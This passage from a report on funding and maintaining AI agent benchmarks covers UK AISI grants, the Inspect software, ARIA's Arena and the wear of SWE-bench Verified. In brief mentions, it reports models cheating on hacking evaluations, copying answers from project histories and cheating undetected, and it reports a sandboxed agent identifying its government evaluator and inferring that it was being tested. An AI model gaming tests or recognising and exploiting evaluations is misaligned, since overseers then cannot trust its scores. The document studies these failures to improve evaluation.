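| Systemic AI Safety grants | £4 million at first | Up to £200,000 | 20 | None by title; two projects evaluate agents |
| Challenge Fund | £5 million | £50,000 to £200,000 | Not published | Unknown |
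| Alignment Project | £27 million, partly from companies, charities and other governments | £50,000 to £1 million | 60 | One of seven described projects promises benchmarks, not necessarily for agents |

The three budgets total £36 million, nearly twice the $25 million that Open Philanthropy spent on its 2023 call, but judging by the public descriptions, only three projects evaluate agents or are meant to produce benchmarks. AISI may have seen less need to fund tests of agents' abilities because its staff were already writing them. The Challenge Fund could raise the number of such projects if its awards include several benchmarks.

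Some of the Alignment Project's money comes from companies whose models AISI tests. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic and Microsoft are also partners. This is safer than a developer paying for a test of its own model, because the money goes into a common fund and the examples AISI has published are mostly theory. It could still make AISI reluctant to publish bad news about a large donor. Other governments also contribute, and Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reports that a Canadian public programme is paying for four researchers' projects in the scheme.

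AISI said in February 2026 that a second round would open that summer. It later said on the project's website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. Teams hoping to extend or maintain their benchmarks with money from a second round would have needed other funding.

### Inspect as a public product

AISI's most widely used contribution is probably Inspect, software it released in spring 2024. A researcher specifies the tasks, the tools a model may use and how to score the result. Inspect then runs the model through each task, keeps a detailed log and calculates the scores, so another group can repeat the test on a different model.

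Shared software saves a lot of work when many groups run many benchmarks. If ten groups each want to run 20 benchmarks that each have their own software, they need 200 installations. With shared software, somebody has to write or convert each benchmark once and each group has to install the software once, for a total of 30 jobs.

In June 2026 AISI listed some of Inspect's users. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, replaced its own software with Inspect after a three-month trial and now builds all its new evaluations on it. METR has built an evaluation platform on Inspect and contributes code. Some other governments also use Inspect, and more than 240 people have contributed to the main package. Inspect Evals, a separate collection of more than 200 benchmarks, depends on Inspect.

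AISI has since added free tools for the later stages of testing. One set helps evaluators run agents in secure, sealed environments, and another helps them search the logs of an agent's attempts. Another tool, optstop, released in 2026, repeats each test until the estimate is precise enough. If an agent has passed one task in all ten attempts and another in five of ten, an evaluator would learn more from further attempts at the second, so running every task the same number of times wastes some of the usage fees. AISI's *Engineering Playbook*, published in June 2026, covers parts of testing that benchmark papers usually leave out, such as isolating untrusted code and controlling the cost of calls to models.

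Inspect has a reliable maintainer because AISI needs it every week. If a model developer's update breaks Inspect, AISI's staff cannot test that developer's models. Benchmark builders who use Inspect benefit from AISI's repairs without paying for them. They also depend on one government's priorities, but Inspect is open source, so METR and other heavy users could maintain it if AISI stopped. Builders still have to fix faulty tasks in their own benchmarks.

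### ARIA's Arena as a continuing service

In March 2026 ARIA invited bids to build and run the Arena, a public competition in which AI agents deal with other agents that may be hostile. The Arena is part of Scaling Trust, a £49.8 million programme on secure interaction between agents. ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026) sets aside about £10 million over three years. The initial contract lasts one year, and ARIA can extend it if the work is good.

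The Arena is to host both benchmarks and challenges. Each benchmark scores one agent, or part of one, on a specific ability, and anyone can download it and run it locally. In a challenge, several agents interact live, each with a task to complete and security rules to follow. In one of ARIA's examples, each agent has private data, and the agents earn points for working out which items they have in common but lose points if any agent learns more than that. Some entrants can play attackers, whose only aim is to make another agent break its rules.

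ARIA wants to plot usefulness and security as separate scores, because a single average could give the same score to a secure but useless agent and a useful but insecure one. An agent that refuses to talk to anyone, for example, never leaks a secret but can't do its job. ARIA considers most current agents to be at the other extreme.

ARIA's contract includes maintenance. ARIA scheduled the prototype for May and June, public testing for July to September, and a launch in October 2026, followed by continuous improvement. Every quarter it can retire old challenges and add new ones, and it plans to publish a snapshot of the rankings. It tentatively set aside £250,000 a quarter for prizes, plus £1 million for each "season". The schedule depended on finding a suitable contractor, and ARIA was prepared to keep the call open until it found one.

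The contractor also has to defend the Arena against contestants who might submit an agent that breaks out of its environment, invent dozens of identities to manipulate the rankings, or steal other teams' strategies. ARIA offered to discuss sharing legal liability for such attacks, since few firms would accept it alone.

ARIA will pay the contractor in arrears for time and materials, and may add payments linked to usage. This shifts much of the risk of an overrun to ARIA, which is reasonable when nobody knows how contestants will attack the system. But the contractor earns nothing extra by working faster, so ARIA's main leverage is its decision whether to renew the contract.

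ARIA's budget for the Arena is about £3.3 million a year. That is more than the largest grant under Open Philanthropy's 2023 call paid in total, though it also covers a public website, a live platform and early work with robots. A conventional benchmark would cost much less to keep running. The contract cannot outlast the three-year programme, but ARIA's starting position is that all new code will have an open licence. Another organisation could then take over the Arena if it had the staff and money to host it.

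### Public research money in the United States

General science funding can pay for an agent benchmark without a dedicated programme. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026), an American example, tests agents on particle-physics analysis, using data and simulations from CMS, a large detector at the European laboratory CERN. The US National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, supported the work through an institute for AI and fundamental physics. The US Department of Energy and the Swiss National Science Foundation also supported individual researchers. DARPA helped fund another benchmark, OpenAgentSafety.

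Physicists who want agents to do their analyses have a professional reason to build such a test and to notice its faults. However, a government that relies on researchers' initiative has little control over which abilities they test. Particle physics, for example, has a well-organised research community and good public data, but it is not the most urgent area for a security agency.

Governments also work together using their own staff, without paying outsiders. In July 2025 AISI reported on a joint exercise with other countries to improve methods for testing agents, which covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking. A year later AISI and CAISI, its American counterpart, jointly assessed the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

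### The price of keeping tests private

AISI says it cannot publish all its methods because its work is sensitive. Secrecy reduces contamination, avoids giving attackers a tested list of useful techniques, and lets AISI draw on what the security services know about real threats.

The main drawback of private tests is that outsiders cannot check them for mistakes. Epoch AI found many errors in FrontierMath even after experts had vetted the problems, so a government's internal review is unlikely to catch everything. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its hacking evaluations. It deserves credit for publishing that result, but outsiders could not have discovered the problem themselves. Anyone who sees only the final score has to trust both the tasks and the institute that wrote them.

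Private tests can reveal information to both the model and its developer. An agent that AISI put in a sealed environment on its research platform identified the institute by name, worked out who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. A model that detects it is in a government laboratory may infer that it is being tested. Running a model on its developer's servers can reveal the tasks to the developer.

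Partial openness can reduce these costs. *HEP-Ex-Bench* published its scoring software and one set of data, but kept other test data sealed along with the code that generates it. Outsiders can inspect the method without seeing the answers. Researchers can develop an agent on the public data and ask the benchmark's team to score it on the sealed data. This is more expensive to maintain than a simple download because the team has to process these requests for as long as the benchmark is in use.

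For tests of hacking or weapons skills, AISI could instead let a second government check its private tasks. Its joint work with CAISI is a step toward this, although two allied agencies may overlook the same problems. AISI could also publish a test once the leading models have passed all of it, unless the tasks would help an attacker.

### Builder, buyer and grant-maker

AISI's relationship to a test depends on which of its budgets paid for it:

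| | Builder | Buyer | Grant-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the subject | AISI | AISI, in its specification | Researchers, within AISI's priorities |
| Who does the work | AISI's staff | A contractor, or the winner of a bounty | A university or nonprofit |
| What the public usually sees | Results and some methods | Little beyond the size of the contract | Papers, and often data and code |
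| Who repairs the test later | AISI | AISI, or the contractor if the contract covers it | The researchers, if they can find the time and money |

When AISI builds a test itself, it can rewrite a faulty task as soon as it notices the problem. Its staff are a fixed cost, and they can move on to a harder test when models pass the old one. But they can cover only so many subjects, and everyone else depends on what AISI decides to publish. When AISI buys one, it can bring in specialists for a few months and still own a test it knows how to run. The bounty worked this way, since AISI agreed to maintain the evaluations it accepted.

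Grants give AISI the least control, but they are its best way to get ideas its staff would not have had, including unwelcome ones. For example, the ELLIS researchers might find that models recognise the kind of tests AISI uses. AISI would want to know that, even though it would cast doubt on its own results.

A grant-funded team could secure some upkeep by persuading AISI to adopt its benchmark, as AISI did with Cybench and LAB-Bench for testing models before release. AISI would then have its own reason to keep a working copy, but much less reason to correct the public version or to publicly test each new model on it.

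## How a finished benchmark wears out

A benchmark can stop running or stop being informative even if its tasks stay the same. The software it depends on changes, models learn its answers or become good enough to solve every task, and reviewers find faults that its builders missed. The best-documented example is SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair that OpenAI released in August 2024 and abandoned in February 2026.

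Each task in SWE-bench Verified comes from a real fault report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent sees the report and the code as it stood before the repair, and has to fix the fault. Hidden tests then check the repair and whether everything else still works. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, contained many unfair tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the new version was meant to be more reliable. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

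Benchmarks wear out in five ways:

| Kind of wear | Sign in the scores | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Changing software | Tasks crash, or a model's score moves although the model is the same | Repair the software and rerun the tests |
| Drifting websites and services | Correct attempts begin to fail | Update the task, or use a fixed copy of the site |
| Faulty tasks and graders | Scores stall below 100%, or poor solutions pass | Correct or remove the tasks |
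| Contamination | Models pass tasks that the instructions don't make solvable | Write new tasks |
| Saturation | The best models bunch together near the top | Build a harder successor |

### Changing software

A benchmark depends on software that other people maintain, and a new version may remove or change something the benchmark needs. Arcadia Impact, the London organisation that maintains Inspect Evals, reported that some evaluations stopped running when a Hugging Face library moved to version 4.0.0. Other evaluations can start to behave differently without anyone noticing, which is worse than a crash because they still produce scores. If a new version cut off long files, for example, agents would miss information and readers might blame the models.

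To catch such errors, the maintainers run strong models on part of each benchmark and check that the result is within 5% of the original. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, report that larger differences are fairly common, because the original researchers often leave out the exact settings. Chance can also cause them. On 100 pass-or-fail tasks, a model with a true success rate of 50% will score below 45% or above 55% more than a quarter of the time. The maintainers have to repeat their manual tests whenever the code changes.

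Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its computers. Typical causes are conflicting software versions and tests that need the internet. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, so their scores cover slightly different sets of tasks. Leaving out the 16 tasks could change a score by at most 3.2 points. A bigger change came in February 2026, when Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and usage limits. Scores rose significantly, and Epoch AI tested key models again because comparing old scores with new ones would have made the upgrade look like progress in AI.

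This kind of wear is repairable. The developers of SWE-bench have fixed many of the broken tasks, and Anthropic's later tests used all 500.

### Drifting websites and services

If a task sends an agent to a live website, the correct answer can change when the site does. The grader may then reject an answer from an agent that read the page correctly. SWE-bench Verified has a mild version of this problem because some of its tests need the internet. Epoch AI blocks internet access to keep agents from looking up the human-written fix, so those tests can't run.

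Builders can avoid drift by hosting their own copies of websites, as Xu and colleagues did for TheAgentCompany. But the copy stays the same while real websites change, so the benchmark gradually becomes a test of using old websites. Someone has to update the copy, and every update makes new scores harder to compare with earlier ones.

The companies' interfaces to their models can also distort scores. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro on biology tasks, but the interface did not accept a type of file that some tasks supply, so the model's score on those tasks was too low for a reason unrelated to biology. A maintainer could correct the score by repeating the run once the interface accepts the files, but only if someone is still checking whether it does.

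### Faulty tasks and graders

Most faults are present from the start, but they matter more as models improve. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible. Those tasks account for one in eight of the best model's failures when it scores 20%, and half when it scores 80%.

SWE-bench Verified had reached that stage by early 2026. OpenAI reported that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and investigated whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. It picked 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks.

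In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required one particular way of writing the solution. One set of tests called a function named "get_annotation", a name that the task description never mentions, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, one task describes a single mathematical bug, but its tests come from a repair that fixed three.

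The 82 tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so an agent that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%. The best score was already 80.9%, which left little room to measure real improvement. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the error rate at 5% to 10% and called it relatively low, but it now labels the benchmark "flawed". The engineers who checked the tasks in 2024 had a harder job than the later reviewers, who could use o3's repeated failures to decide where to look.

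Graders can also be too lenient. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed agents' solutions that had passed the tests, along with the original human repairs. They would have rejected many of the agents' solutions. Maintainers care about readability as well as function, so a rejection does not prove that the code was wrong. It does show that a solution can pass SWE-bench Verified without being ready to use.

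A maintainer can correct or remove faulty tasks, but scores from before and after the change can't then be compared. Anthropic found that its grader for Cybench, the hacking benchmark, had marked some successful attempts as failures, and warned that its corrected figures might not match those it had published before. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every published ranking should come with an audit trail. This would include audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaned-up subset.

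### Contamination

OpenAI also looked for signs that models had seen the tasks in training. It gave GPT-5 each task with its solution, and let it use up to 15 turns to try to elicit details from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Gemini reproduced one solution, including the line numbers, when given only the task's identifier.

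The effect of exposure on scores is clearest in the faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only", which the description does not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the project's release notes. A model would need to have memorised the project to pass such a task, so the benchmark was partly measuring exposure. OpenAI's probe shows that exposure happened, but not how many points it added to each model's score.

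Builders cannot remove tasks from models that have already learned them, so they can only write new tasks and protect them better, for example by putting the files behind a password or keeping some tasks private. Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that private test data slows saturation, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, too few to settle the question. Private tasks are also harder for outsiders to use. Abbas and colleagues complain that there is no standard way to run a model on someone else's private set.

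A leak inside the environment is easier to fix. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped the successor benchmark SWE-Bench Pro after some models copied answers from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Epoch AI prevents this on SWE-bench Verified by deleting every record made after the fault report.

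### Saturation

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 Cybench puzzles it was tested on, in all ten attempts at each. Technical constraints kept Anthropic from running the benchmark's other five puzzles. Its earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 had also scored 100%, and Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 89%. Anthropic concluded that the benchmark was no longer informative enough about the best models. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 tied on Cybench but differed on CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks on reproducing known flaws in real software. Mythos Preview scored 83% there and Opus 4.6 scored 67%.

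A benchmark that is saturated for the best models can still separate weaker ones. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) tests an open model and its peers. Even with ten attempts at each of Cybench's 40 puzzles, Llama 4 Maverick solved seven and Qwen3-Coder solved ten. Cybench is therefore still useful for testing whether a small, freely available model can hack.

The usual remedy is a harder benchmark, but *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether the old one can still be useful. The researchers took benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and hacking, and picked out the easy tasks, which the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved. A language model compared newer models' successful attempts at these tasks with those of older models, and the researchers used its verdicts to predict how the newer models would do on the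 hard tasks. The prediction error was 5.3 times smaller than when they assumed that every new model was as good as the average old one.

The method would be cheap, because it needs no new tasks. But in mathematics and science it did no better than that assumption in four of the ten periods tested. Judges from late 2024 also underestimated the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The method may therefore fail when a new type of model appears, which is when an early warning matters most.

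### When the successor wears out too

A benchmark needs repairs when software or websites change or when a few tasks are faulty, but widespread contamination and saturation require a successor. SWE-bench Verified needed both repairs and a successor, and in February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation within the year, after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark was faulty. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. A closer review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken.

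The successor's faults resemble those in SWE-bench Verified because its tasks come from the same kind of source. Programmers write tests to check one specific change, often after a long discussion that the agent never sees. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing models, which would cost more.

AI agents have made it easier to find faults in a benchmark, but finding them is of little use if nobody corrects them. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audited the whole set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, but the benchmark's maintainers did not reply to the report.

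### From LAB-Bench to LABBench2

Some of the people behind LAB-Bench, FutureHouse's biology benchmark, released a successor, LABBench2, in April 2026. Laurent and colleagues explain that the original was designed around the limits of 2024 models. Its questions were multiple-choice, DNA sequences appeared in the question text, and models saw figures without the papers they came from. Models have since approached or passed human level in several categories, including planning how to join pieces of DNA.

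Two models can both beat human experts and still have clearly different scores, so beating experts does not mean a benchmark is saturated. LAB-Bench wore out unevenly. Its questions about biological databases were hard in 2024, when models had little access to search tools, and are still hard.

LABBench2 has 1,912 tasks, most of which require open-ended answers. The questions on figures come in three versions, in which the model receives the image, receives the whole paper, or has to find the paper itself. For 14 tasks on joining DNA, the model has to write the full laboratory procedure, and a program simulates it to see whether it would work. New categories cover patents, clinical trials and why experts excluded a study from a review.

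Models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on LABBench2 than on the matching parts of LAB-Bench. Laurent and colleagues attribute the gap to the more realistic tasks, but the change from multiple-choice to open questions would account for some of it. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options will score 70% on a multiple-choice test and 60% on an open one. Some of the gap might also come from models having seen the older questions in training.

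FutureHouse's grant ran for two years from March 2024, according to Good Ventures' *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development*, so it was due to end the month before LABBench2 appeared. Most of LABBench2's authors work at a company, Edison Scientific. They thank the experts who wrote the questions but name no funder, so it is unclear whether any of the grant went towards the successor.

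### Grant-funded benchmarks from award to saturation

Four of the benchmarks from Open Philanthropy's 2023 call have a confirmed grant and a known release date:

| Benchmark | Award | Release | Best score at release | Best score found for 2026 | Stopped separating the best models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench | March 2024 | July 2024 | Below people in most categories | Near or above people in several categories | From about 2025 in some categories, not in others |
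| Cybench | July 2024 | August 2024 | 17.5% | 100%, on 35 of 40 puzzles | 2026 |
| TheAgentCompany | March 2024 | December 2024 | 24% | None confirmed | Unknown |
| CVE-Bench | January 2024 | March 2025 | 13% | 93% | Probably 2026 |

The 2026 figure for CVE-Bench comes from *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), a survey that lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the best performer. The survey does not state whether the model received a description of each flaw, so the score may not be comparable with the earlier 13%. With 40 tasks, a score of 93% has a standard error of about four points. A perfect score would be less than two standard errors higher, so the benchmark can almost no longer distinguish between the leading models.

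Cybench went from release to saturation in about 20 months, and CVE-Bench was close to saturation after 17. SWE-bench Verified, which did not come out of Open Philanthropy's first call, lasted 18 months before OpenAI abandoned it. Grants under that call ran for six months to two years, which had to cover both building the benchmark and using it. CVE-Bench took 14 months to appear, so a one-year grant would have run out before its release. A two-year grant would have left ten months for upkeep, and the benchmark would have had no support for the next seven months, when it was still informative.

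The gap is therefore fairly short for benchmarks of this difficulty. An extra year of support after a two-year grant would have covered nearly all the time in which Cybench and CVE-Bench could distinguish between the best models. Tests like those Open Philanthropy requested in 2025, with tasks that take experts days, should last longer but also take longer to build, so more of their useful life would probably fall after the grant.

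Other benchmarks also age quickly. Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 and found that 42.9% of those less than two years old were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, points out that this difference is not statistically significant. Age alone is a poor guide to when a benchmark will wear out, and many wear out within the length of a grant.

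These lifetimes are rough estimates from a handful of well-known benchmarks. Developers run their best models on well-known tests, so saturation is easiest to date for the most successful grants. A benchmark that nobody runs on new models may be saturated without anyone knowing. The dates mark when someone published a high score, which may be months after a model could first achieve it, and testers used different scaffolds and sets of tasks. Good Ventures gives no end date for the Stanford grant behind Cybench, so it is unclear whether the funding outlasted the benchmark.

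The dates also don't show whether more money would have helped. Paid maintainers could have found the errors in Cybench's grading sooner, but they could not have stopped models from learning to solve 40 fixed puzzles. Saturation doesn't end the need for repairs, because people who test smaller models on Cybench still need its environments to run and its grader to be right.

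## Paying for upkeep after the grant ends

Open Philanthropy's grants helped pay for two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and CVE-Bench. Both have copies in Inspect Evals, the public collection of benchmarks that run on AISI's Inspect software. AISI pays Arcadia Impact to maintain the collection under contracts that began in January 2025, so government money covers part of the upkeep of both benchmarks. This is the best-documented case of paid upkeep, because Arcadia Impact published its budget and staffing when it ran short of money in September 2025.

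### What the maintainers do

The collection began in May 2024 as a set of examples for users of Inspect, according to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*. AISI, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, a Canadian centre for AI research, formally launched it that November with dozens of benchmarks. In AISI's launch post, *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire explained that organisations had each kept their own versions of the same benchmarks, which duplicated work and left it without outside review. Agent benchmarks had been especially slow to set up. The collection let users run Cybench with a single command, and CAISI later based its own version on the collection's copy.

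Volunteers wrote much of the code. Abbas and colleagues describe groups of five to ten engineers who worked under one manager for five weeks. Each volunteer wrote a plan, converted a published benchmark to Inspect, and checked a partner's work. AISI paid for development and maintenance, and Open Philanthropy paid for coordinating the volunteers.

Before accepting a benchmark, the maintainers read the logs to confirm that a leading model or a person can complete the tasks, since a broken tool would make every model look incompetent. Contributors also check that scores match the published ones to within 5%. They run the whole benchmark if they can afford it, but often run only a random 10% to 20% of the tasks or spend $100 on model usage. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, the average attempt costs $48.40, so $100 covers two attempts. That is too few to establish a match within 5%, so for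 long tasks the check depends mostly on people reading logs.

A benchmark still needs work after it enters the collection. Users report faults, contributors propose changes, and a maintainer has to check whether each change alters the scores. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* asks contributors to raise a benchmark's version number whenever a change could affect results, so that readers do not compare scores from different versions. Maintainers cannot fix every problem by changing code. According to Inspect Evals, the publisher Art of Problem Solving used a copyright notice to force the removal of the MATH dataset. In such a case, a maintainer can only look for a lawful replacement or drop the test.

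### The shortage of 2025

By September 2025 the collection had more than 90 benchmarks, and its users included AISI, CAISI, METR and RAND. Arcadia Impact valued the work it had delivered for AISI since January at about £110,000. The figure is approximate because the first contract also covered related work. Arcadia Impact had also spent some of its own money on extra contractors.

Arcadia Impact asked AISI to fund the equivalent of 3.0 full-time staff, up from 1.5. AISI's budget was tight, and a new requirement meant that 20% value-added tax came out of the contract's total. Arcadia Impact expected £53,000 for September to November, enough for the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff.

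The team aimed to answer a proposed change within three days and any follow-up within 24 hours, and to respond to a fault report within three days, usually with a repair. Contributors endorsed these targets. Judging by past data, meeting them more than 80% of the time took at least 68 hours of engineering, and the team expected to have fewer than 45. Arcadia Impact did not state the period, but the figures are probably weekly, because 1.2 people working 37.5 hours each would provide 45 hours a week. In that case, prompt replies alone would require 1.8 full-time engineers. The estimate left out growth in demand and urgent requests from important users, which sometimes needed an answer within about 24 hours.

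Users were already making up for the shortage with their own time. Six AISI staff and two CAISI staff sent detailed feedback that September. Some users did not trust the code enough to use it without checking it first. The reported problems included crashes, faulty tasks and silent failures, such as badly configured tools or an agent that cheated without being detected. If ten organisations each spent one working day a year checking each of 30 benchmarks, they would spend 300 days in total, more than one person's working year, and most of that work would repeat what another organisation had done.

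Arcadia Impact then asked for $50,000 on Manifund, where donors called regrantors give away money on behalf of others. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, gave $10,000, and the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda gave the last $20,000. Both said that a larger funder should take over, and Hobbhahn thought the project deserved hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. The $50,000 brought the quarter's budget to about £90,000, which would pay for roughly three staff.

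Arcadia Impact was raising money, so it had a reason to emphasise the shortage. The contributors whose statements it published were happy with the service, and one reported that maintainers had reviewed five of six changes within three working days. Arcadia Impact was therefore warning about the future, when reviews and repairs might almost stop. The project might have suited Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, which included evaluation infrastructure, but that call had closed to new applicants on 1 April. A fixed deadline suits someone planning a new benchmark better than a maintainer whose contract shrinks in September.

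### Handing the work back to builders

The $50,000 covered one quarter. The collection kept growing, and by spring 2026 it had more than 120 benchmarks. On 8 May 2026 the maintainers stopped accepting code for new ones. Builders now keep the code in their own repositories and send Inspect Evals a short file that points to it. The existing benchmarks remain in the collection, and outsiders can still submit repairs. The advice on writing new benchmarks moved to a template that Generality Labs maintains.

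Inspect Evals gives two reasons for the change. First, results are reproducible only if the software versions stay fixed, but benchmarks that share one installation can require different versions of the same library. Second, users wanted thorough checks, but imposing them on every submission discouraged builders and took too much of the maintainers' time. The managers of Helm, a tool for installing server software, had also replaced their shared collection of packages with a register after facing similar problems.

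According to Inspect Evals, users install each benchmark in the register separately, from a fixed version of its author's code, so a change to one benchmark can't break another. But the fixed version gets no repairs unless the author makes them and updates the listing. For a benchmark built with a grant, the author may be a researcher whose money has run out. In 2024, a team could hope to hand a finished benchmark to paid maintainers, but now it has to maintain the benchmark itself, even if the register lists it. The register also blocks few submissions, since most of its quality checks only inform users.

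AI agents may reduce the work of maintaining benchmarks. Inspect Evals provides instructions for agents to investigate and fix failing tests, submit the changes, and search every benchmark for a particular kind of problem. Jay, the project's head of technology and standards, wrote on a forum that work on agents had taken up most of his time that quarter. Contributors must still review and test agent-written code before submitting it, and the maintainers then review it again. If agents make changes easier to write, the maintainers may have more of them to review.

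The staff also had little job security. Jay described the developers as remote contractors and said that a restructuring had left hiring uncertain. When a maintainer leaves, the replacement has to relearn the peculiarities of many benchmarks.

### What a year of upkeep costs

At full staffing, the collection cost £90,000 a quarter, or £360,000 a year. That is about £4,000 a year for each of its roughly 90 benchmarks, or $5,400 at the exchange rate implied by Arcadia Impact's figures. The total includes some work on new benchmarks but excludes writing new tasks, collecting human baselines and the unpaid work of volunteers.

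Upkeep costs vary widely around the average, because an agent benchmark with its own websites needs more repairs than a list of questions. If 30 of the 90 are agent benchmarks and each takes five times as much work as a question set, a question set would cost about £1,700 a year and an agent benchmark about £8,600. A benchmark with its own maintainer would cost more, because Inspect Evals spreads its tools and management over the whole collection. The project's budget is £120,000 a year per full-time person, so half a day a week on a single benchmark would cost £12,000 a year.

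Building benchmarks costs far more than maintaining them. The median grant from Open Philanthropy's 2023 call, $756,000, would have paid to maintain the whole collection for about a year and a half. Manifund's $50,000 was 0.2% of the $25 million Open Philanthropy spent on that call.

But £4,000 a year only keeps a benchmark running. It does not replace leaked tasks or show how new models perform. The sample budget for 40 office tasks gives prices for that work. Writing, checking and baselining one task costs about $7,400, and giving one model five attempts at every task costs about $9,700. If a team replaces four tasks and tests four models a year, upkeep costs as follows:

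| Yearly work | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs and review | The average for Inspect Evals | $5,400 |
| New tasks | Four, with checks and human baselines | $29,600 |
| Tests of new models | Four models, five attempts per task | $38,800 |
| **Total** | | **$73,800** |

The total is about 12% of the $633,000 it would cost to build the benchmark, before overheads. Model usage fees make up more than half of the total. Adding one model as expensive as GPT-6 Astra would cost another $79,000, more than doubling the total. Because repairs are much cheaper than keeping results up to date, a funder should decide separately whether to pay for each.

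Paying for repairs also doesn't preserve old results. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (Qin and Tong, 2026) checked whether an earlier published result could be reconstructed for each of 124 evaluations in a fixed copy of Inspect Evals. For 110 of them, the necessary evidence was missing. The most common problems were that nothing tied the published result to specific saved evidence, and that results for the models being compared were unavailable. In some cases the record of a language-model judge's decisions was missing. It may still be possible to run these tests today, but a new run produces new evidence and can't show whether the old conclusion was right.

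Saved results matter because different ways of counting can change a ranking. Attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.0 in 20.8% of cases and against GPT-4o mini in 27.2% under the published method for AgentDojo, the hijacking test. Qin and Tong recounted the same outcomes, taking into account whether the agent also did its ordinary job, and got 32.0% for Gemini and 19.7% for GPT-4o mini. Claude 3.5 came first either way. Readers can make such comparisons only if the team has kept the outcome of every attempt. Saving the outcomes during the test takes little work, and a maintainer hired two years later may be unable to recover them, so the original grant should cover this work.

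### Six ways to pay

Funders have several ways to cover these costs:

| Method | Example | Sum | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-on grant | Daniel Kang's hacking benchmarks | $265,000 | Two years from April 2025 |
| General support | Epoch AI | $22.7 million | Awarded in October 2026; length not stated |
| Service contract | Inspect Evals | £53,000 | Three months in 2025 |
| Reserve within the first grant | ForecastBench | Probably $100,000 | Three years |
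| Payments from users | Epoch AI's set of unsolved mathematics problems | Not published | From July 2026 |
| Planned retirement | ARIA's Arena | Part of about £10 million | Every quarter for three years |

### Follow-on grants

A follow-on grant lets the funder wait to see which benchmarks people use. If only six of 23 projects need further support, the funder can spend its money on those six. By then it also knows the team and can ask for a list of the benchmark's faults and users.

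Kang's second award shows the appeal of this method and its main weakness. The two-year award came in April 2025, a month after CVE-Bench was released, and covers the whole period in which that benchmark could distinguish between the leading models. Its $265,000 would also be enough to maintain a 40-task benchmark for about three and a half years, at $73,800 a year. But Good Ventures lists the purpose as developing hacking benchmarks and does not mention maintaining them. Kang may have spent some of the money on repairs, but the stated purpose did not require it.

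A funder can counter the usual preference for new work by inviting applications only for repairs, with a shorter form and smaller awards. Even then, the team may have broken up before a late second grant arrives.

### General support

Since June 2022, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has given Epoch AI about $44.4 million in six awards of general support, which Epoch AI can spend as it judges best. The latest award, of $22.7 million, is more than two and a half times the previous one.

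General support suits upkeep because faults appear unpredictably. Few funders would have known to ask for the work Epoch AI did in February 2026, when it rebuilt its set-up for SWE-bench Verified and retested key models. An organisation with general support can start such work without writing a proposal. It can also keep engineers employed between projects, so the person who built an environment is still there to repair it.

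With general support, outsiders cannot tell how much of the money goes to upkeep, and the organisation may spend it all on new work. Epoch AI received $8.5 million in general support in April 2025 but did not correct the errors in FrontierMath until June 2026. It also received separate payments for work on that benchmark, which suggests that it helps to have someone pay for, or at least ask about, a particular repair.

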